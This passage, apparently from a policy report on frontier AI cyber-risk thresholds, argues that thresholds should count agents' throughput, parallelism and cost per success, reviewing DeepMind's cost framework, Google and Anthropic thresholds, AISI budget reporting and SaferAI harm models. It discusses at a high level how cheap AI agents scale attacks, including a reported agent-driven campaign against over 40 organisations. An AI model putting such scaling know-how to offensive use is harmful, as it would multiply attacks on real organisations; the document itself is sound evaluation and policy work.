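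The 5.2 release also shows that a model's speed and price can change along with its skill. The new models generate text up to 30% faster than the 5.1 versions and cost less, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. For twice the price, customers can use a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. With no gain in skill, an agent that spent nearly all its time generating text could make up to 2.5 times as many attempts in a day, but each attempt would cost twice as much.

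### Thresholds that do contain numbers

OpenAI and Anthropic have both included numbers for speed or cost in thresholds for AI that automates AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as "within a factor of 5". It is also met if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, probably because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, if progress normally multiplies a combined measure of computing power and efficiency by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81 in a year.

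These numbers are easier to set because a company can observe its own research and payroll. It can't count all the attacks carried out with its models, especially if people download and run the models themselves, but it can measure an agent's cost per success on a fixed set of tasks and how many successes it achieves in a day. Irregular's comparison of Astra and Sol already provides a relative measure of cost per success.

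## How should throughput, parallelism and cost enter a threshold?

Published proposals already contain most of the parts needed for a threshold on speed, scale and cost. Google DeepMind has a method for estimating the cost of each stage of an attack, and AISI and Heelan have proposed ways to report how much was spent on a test. Risk researchers have built models that estimate the expected harm from extra attacks. Companies could adopt the reporting proposals now, but the harm models are still too uncertain to support a limit in dollars.

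### DeepMind's cost framework

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues argued that the main cyber risk from frontier AI is a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that used to take a lot of time, money or skill. They proposed tracking this cost by repeatedly pricing a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation.

To choose attacks for the basket, they studied their 12,000 cases of attempted AI misuse and Google's records of past incidents. They chose seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, favouring those that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. They then used incident timelines from Mandiant and experts' estimates of relative costs to look for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest or most expensive for attackers.

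Concentrating on bottlenecks makes sense because savings elsewhere barely reduce the total cost of an attack. Suppose an attacker spends $100,000, including $80,000 on finding a flaw and $2,000 on choosing a victim. Halving the cost of finding the flaw cuts the total by 40%, while halving the cost of choosing the victim cuts it by 1%.

An evaluator would test a model on the bottlenecks and combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher if the model cuts costs more. The researchers suggested four measures:

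- time to completion, compared with a person or with tools that don't use AI
- success rate
- the skill a user still needs, judged for example by how complex their instructions have to be
- scalability, meaning how well the model can repeat the task against many targets

Scalability comes closest to throughput uplift. But the framework's first test, of an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, reported success rates and so mostly measured skill. The model solved 11 of 50 challenges, including both of the trivial ones but only 4 of the 28 medium ones. The test allowed only 30 commands per challenge, whereas DeepSeek V4 Flash was still finding new solutions after 800 tool calls in the Cybench comparison.

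### What Google did next

Google's cyber tests still aim to estimate how much a model would reduce the average cost of a high-impact attack, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what every stage had cost and how much of that stage AI could foreseeably automate.

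The main result was still the number of challenges solved. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of 13 new challenges that simulated whole attacks. Google concluded that the model had passed an early-warning level but not the capability threshold.

Google gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This accounts for attackers who can afford to keep trying, but ignores what the attempts cost. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 87% chance of solving a challenge within 200 attempts. If it does, it gets the same credit as a model that always succeeds. At $10 an attempt, the first model would cost $1,000 per success on average, and the second would cost $10.

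High-volume attacks also became less prominent when the case studies changed from the 2025 basket, which favoured common attacks, to later studies that covered only the most damaging ones. In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower set of thresholds for risks that are significant but less than severe. These cover AI research, misalignment and weapons such as biological ones, but not cyberattacks. Google says it may extend them to other risks, and a lower cyber threshold would be an obvious way to address large numbers of ordinary attacks.

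### Reporting what a test spent

As a simpler improvement, AISI proposes that evaluators disclose their limits on tokens, turns, time and spending. Some organisations already do, but not consistently. AISI also wants evaluators to measure success across a range of budgets, because a score at a single budget can mislead. In its example, a model's success rate rises from 5% to 30% with a larger budget.

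The curve of success against budget also shows whether the test was long enough. If success has levelled off, a larger budget would probably add little, but if it is still rising at the cut-off, the score is best read as a minimum.

Heelan asked AI companies to publish their attacks on hard targets, successful or not, along with the number of tokens spent. A failure is informative if we know what it cost. Suppose an evaluator makes *N* similar, independent attempts and all fail. If each had probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3 ÷ *N*. We can therefore be fairly confident that *p* is no higher than that, and that the cost per success is at least a third of the total spent.

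If a company spent $300,000 without a single success, an attacker using the same agent on similar targets should expect to pay at least $100,000 per success, whereas spending $300 with the same result would rule out only costs below $100 per success. In either case, the company could truthfully report that its model had failed. GPT-6 Astra's score of zero on Irregular's Elite challenges would be much easier to interpret if Irregular had published how much was spent.

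Heelan also expects current agents to do well against much easier targets, such as the software in routers and internet-connected cameras, and suggests that government institutes test this. Because these devices are very common, testing agents on them would be a better way to learn about throughput than setting another hard puzzle.

### Converting attacks into expected harm

Reporting budgets doesn't determine how many cheap attacks are too many. For that, researchers have tried to estimate the harm the attacks would do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from the non-profit SaferAI and collaborators, models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four quantities:

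$$\text{expected annual harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

Suppose 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $50,000 of damage per success. The expected harm is $5 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attackers, triples the attempts each one makes and raises the success rate to 6%, the expected harm rises to $36 million, just over seven times as much. A test of skill might detect the rise from 5% to 6%, but most of the increase in harm comes from the sixfold rise in the number of attempts.

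The researchers use past incidents to estimate the harm without AI, then estimate how each quantity would change for attackers using a model with a given benchmark score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that experts give a range for each quantity, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of possible harm.

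The inputs are weak. Attackers rarely publish anything about their failures, so even the estimates without AI involve guesswork. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached, nine took part, and they estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five simulated experts.

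On the shared scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. The human experts also disagreed with one another more about quantities than about probabilities, so the estimates that matter most for throughput are among the least certain.

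Errors in the four estimates also multiply, so if each could be off by a factor of two, the final answer could be 16 times too high or too low. The researchers advise against using their figures for decisions yet, and they have not modelled how defenders would respond.

One of their results counts against the importance of throughput. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' stated reasons were that more attempts would raise the risk of being caught by the police, and that attackers would lack the infrastructure. Both limits are plausible, but a language model produced most of these estimates in 2025, before the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used agents against more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The models also count new attackers separately, so AI could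 increase the total number of attacks substantially even if each attacker made few extra attempts.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a similar calculation for the whole of cybercrime. It starts from an estimate of $500 billion in cybercrime damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and all its dollar results are proportional to that figure. It also assumes that AI increases the number of attacks by some fraction of today's total. The paper acknowledges that this estimate of volume could be too low if agents can run attacks by themselves, because the number of attacks may then depend on available computing power instead of the number of criminals.

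### A threshold with a fixed budget

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also proposes a minimum threshold that doesn't depend on dollar estimates. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed all of The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, within 100 million tokens. The threshold would fix the agent's software and the number of attempts in advance. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed it in April 2026.

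To keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval it uses, a single success always meets this condition. A model with a 5% success rate would cross the threshold 40% of the time in a test with 10 attempts, and 99% of the time in a test with 100. The number of attempts is therefore as much a part of the threshold as the token budget.

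Fixing the budget makes companies' results comparable, but the threshold still measures skill, so a model that completed the range for $1 would count the same as one that needed $100. The range is also out of date.

### What a threshold would have to specify

Taken together, these proposals show what a threshold would need to state about each quantity.

| Quantity | What the threshold would have to state | Closest published measure |
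|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Token budget, number of attempts and the agent's software | The fixed conditions in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* |
| Throughput | A time period and a count of distinct targets | The scalability measure proposed by Rodriguez and colleagues |
| Parallelism | An assumed budget for each class of attacker | AISI's success rates at several budgets |
| Cost per attempt | The cost of the same work by a person or an existing tool | The time comparison proposed by Rodriguez and colleagues |

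Counting distinct targets keeps repeated proofs of a single flaw, like Lacrosse's in DARPA's second contest, from inflating throughput. The time period also matters because a search often slows as the easy flaws run out, so an agent's results on the first day may be a poor guide to its results over a year.

Parallelism depends more on money than on the speed of one agent. An attacker with $10,000 could buy about 60 solves of Zero Energy from GPT-6.2 Astra. These would take more than five weeks one after another, but sixty copies running at once could finish most of them within a day or so. A threshold that limited only successes per day would therefore mean little unless it also specified the attacker's budget.

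An intelligence agency can spend far more on an attack than a teenager can. The Frontier Model Forum already recommends that companies state their assumptions about the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and about how capable different attackers are. A threshold would need a figure for the resources of each class of attacker. It should also account for staff, since an attacker with enough money for 1,000 attempts may not have enough people to use the results.

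Cost needs a baseline because a cheap AI attack changes little if an existing tool can do the same thing for less. The baseline also needs a date. In one of its thresholds for biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google instead considers what other public models can already do when it judges whether a release would add risk. A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large change. If ten successive releases each cut the cost of an attack by 20%, the total reduction is 89%, but comparing each release with the previous one would show only a 20% cut. Google's comparison is reasonable for deciding whether one release matters, but a fixed date is better for tracking how dangerous the situation has become.

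A company could publish most of these measurements today. Deciding which values should trigger safeguards is harder, and existing harm models aren't enough to determine them. The choice would require judgement, as deciding what counts as "significant" help or a "hardened" target already does, but outsiders could at least see the numbers used to make it.

### Objections to counting cost

A price cut could move a model across a cost-based threshold even though the model hadn't changed. This makes sense if the threshold is meant to describe risk, though it would seem odd if it were meant to describe the model's abilities. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that attackers can profit from a low success rate if they make enough attempts, and that falling prices make this easier.

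An evaluator who has recorded success rates at each token budget needn't repeat the tests when prices change. If the price per token halves, so does the cost per success at every token budget. An attacker with a fixed amount of money can also afford twice as many tokens, and the evaluator can look up the success rate at that larger budget if the original tests ran that far. Google currently repeats its full assessment when a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and doesn't list a price cut alone among those conditions.

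Testing with large budgets is expensive, but less so than one might expect. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 at AISI's average of about $10 for an attempt of up to 50 million tokens. Measuring success at several budgets needn't cost more than measuring it only at the largest, because the evaluator can record when each attempt succeeded and work out which would have succeeded within a smaller budget. Kassianik and colleagues calculated their scores at a budget of $0.80 this way.

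Tests on real, hard targets cost more. At the price Heelan paid, a billion tokens costs about $1,000, so a search using 100 billion would cost about $100,000, not including the cost of staff to set up the tests and check the results. A large AI company can afford that, but it is a serious expense for an independent evaluator. AISI wants methods for predicting the results of long runs from short ones. Until someone has shown that such predictions are reliable, they are a risky basis for declaring a model safe, because an attacker can pay for the longer run.

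A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could also manipulate the costs. It could test the model with poor tools, choose a wasteful token budget, or set a high price and offer discounts later. It could also choose an unusually cheap human baseline, so that the model appeared to save attackers little. A model that people can download has no single price.

The best protection for a threshold based on speed or cost is to report tokens, time and price separately, fix the test conditions in advance and let outsiders repeat the test. Token counts alone are not enough, because token prices vary widely between models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that companies often rely on private tests that nobody else can check, which weakens skill thresholds too. No regulator currently enforces a shared cyber threshold. California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework,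 but not for falling short of a common standard.

The hardest objection to answer is that defenders benefit from cheap models too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* leaves defensive uses of AI out of its estimates of added harm, so the estimates are probably too high. The paper calculates that if better defences prevented 75% of the added harm from high-volume attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. If they prevented all of it, about $18 billion from more skilled intrusions would remain. Both results assume that defensive AI does nothing to stop those intrusions, so they don't prove that attackers gain more overall.

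When a model crosses a threshold, its developer can still give defenders access first, as Anthropic does by restricting Mythos to approved organisations. But on the paper's central assumptions, keeping added harm below $1 billion a year would require restrictions strict enough to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with a public release. That percentage is only as reliable as the harm estimate behind it, but controls anywhere near that strict could also exclude many legitimate users. These could include volunteers who maintain open-source software, who have less money than most defenders to spend on alternatives.
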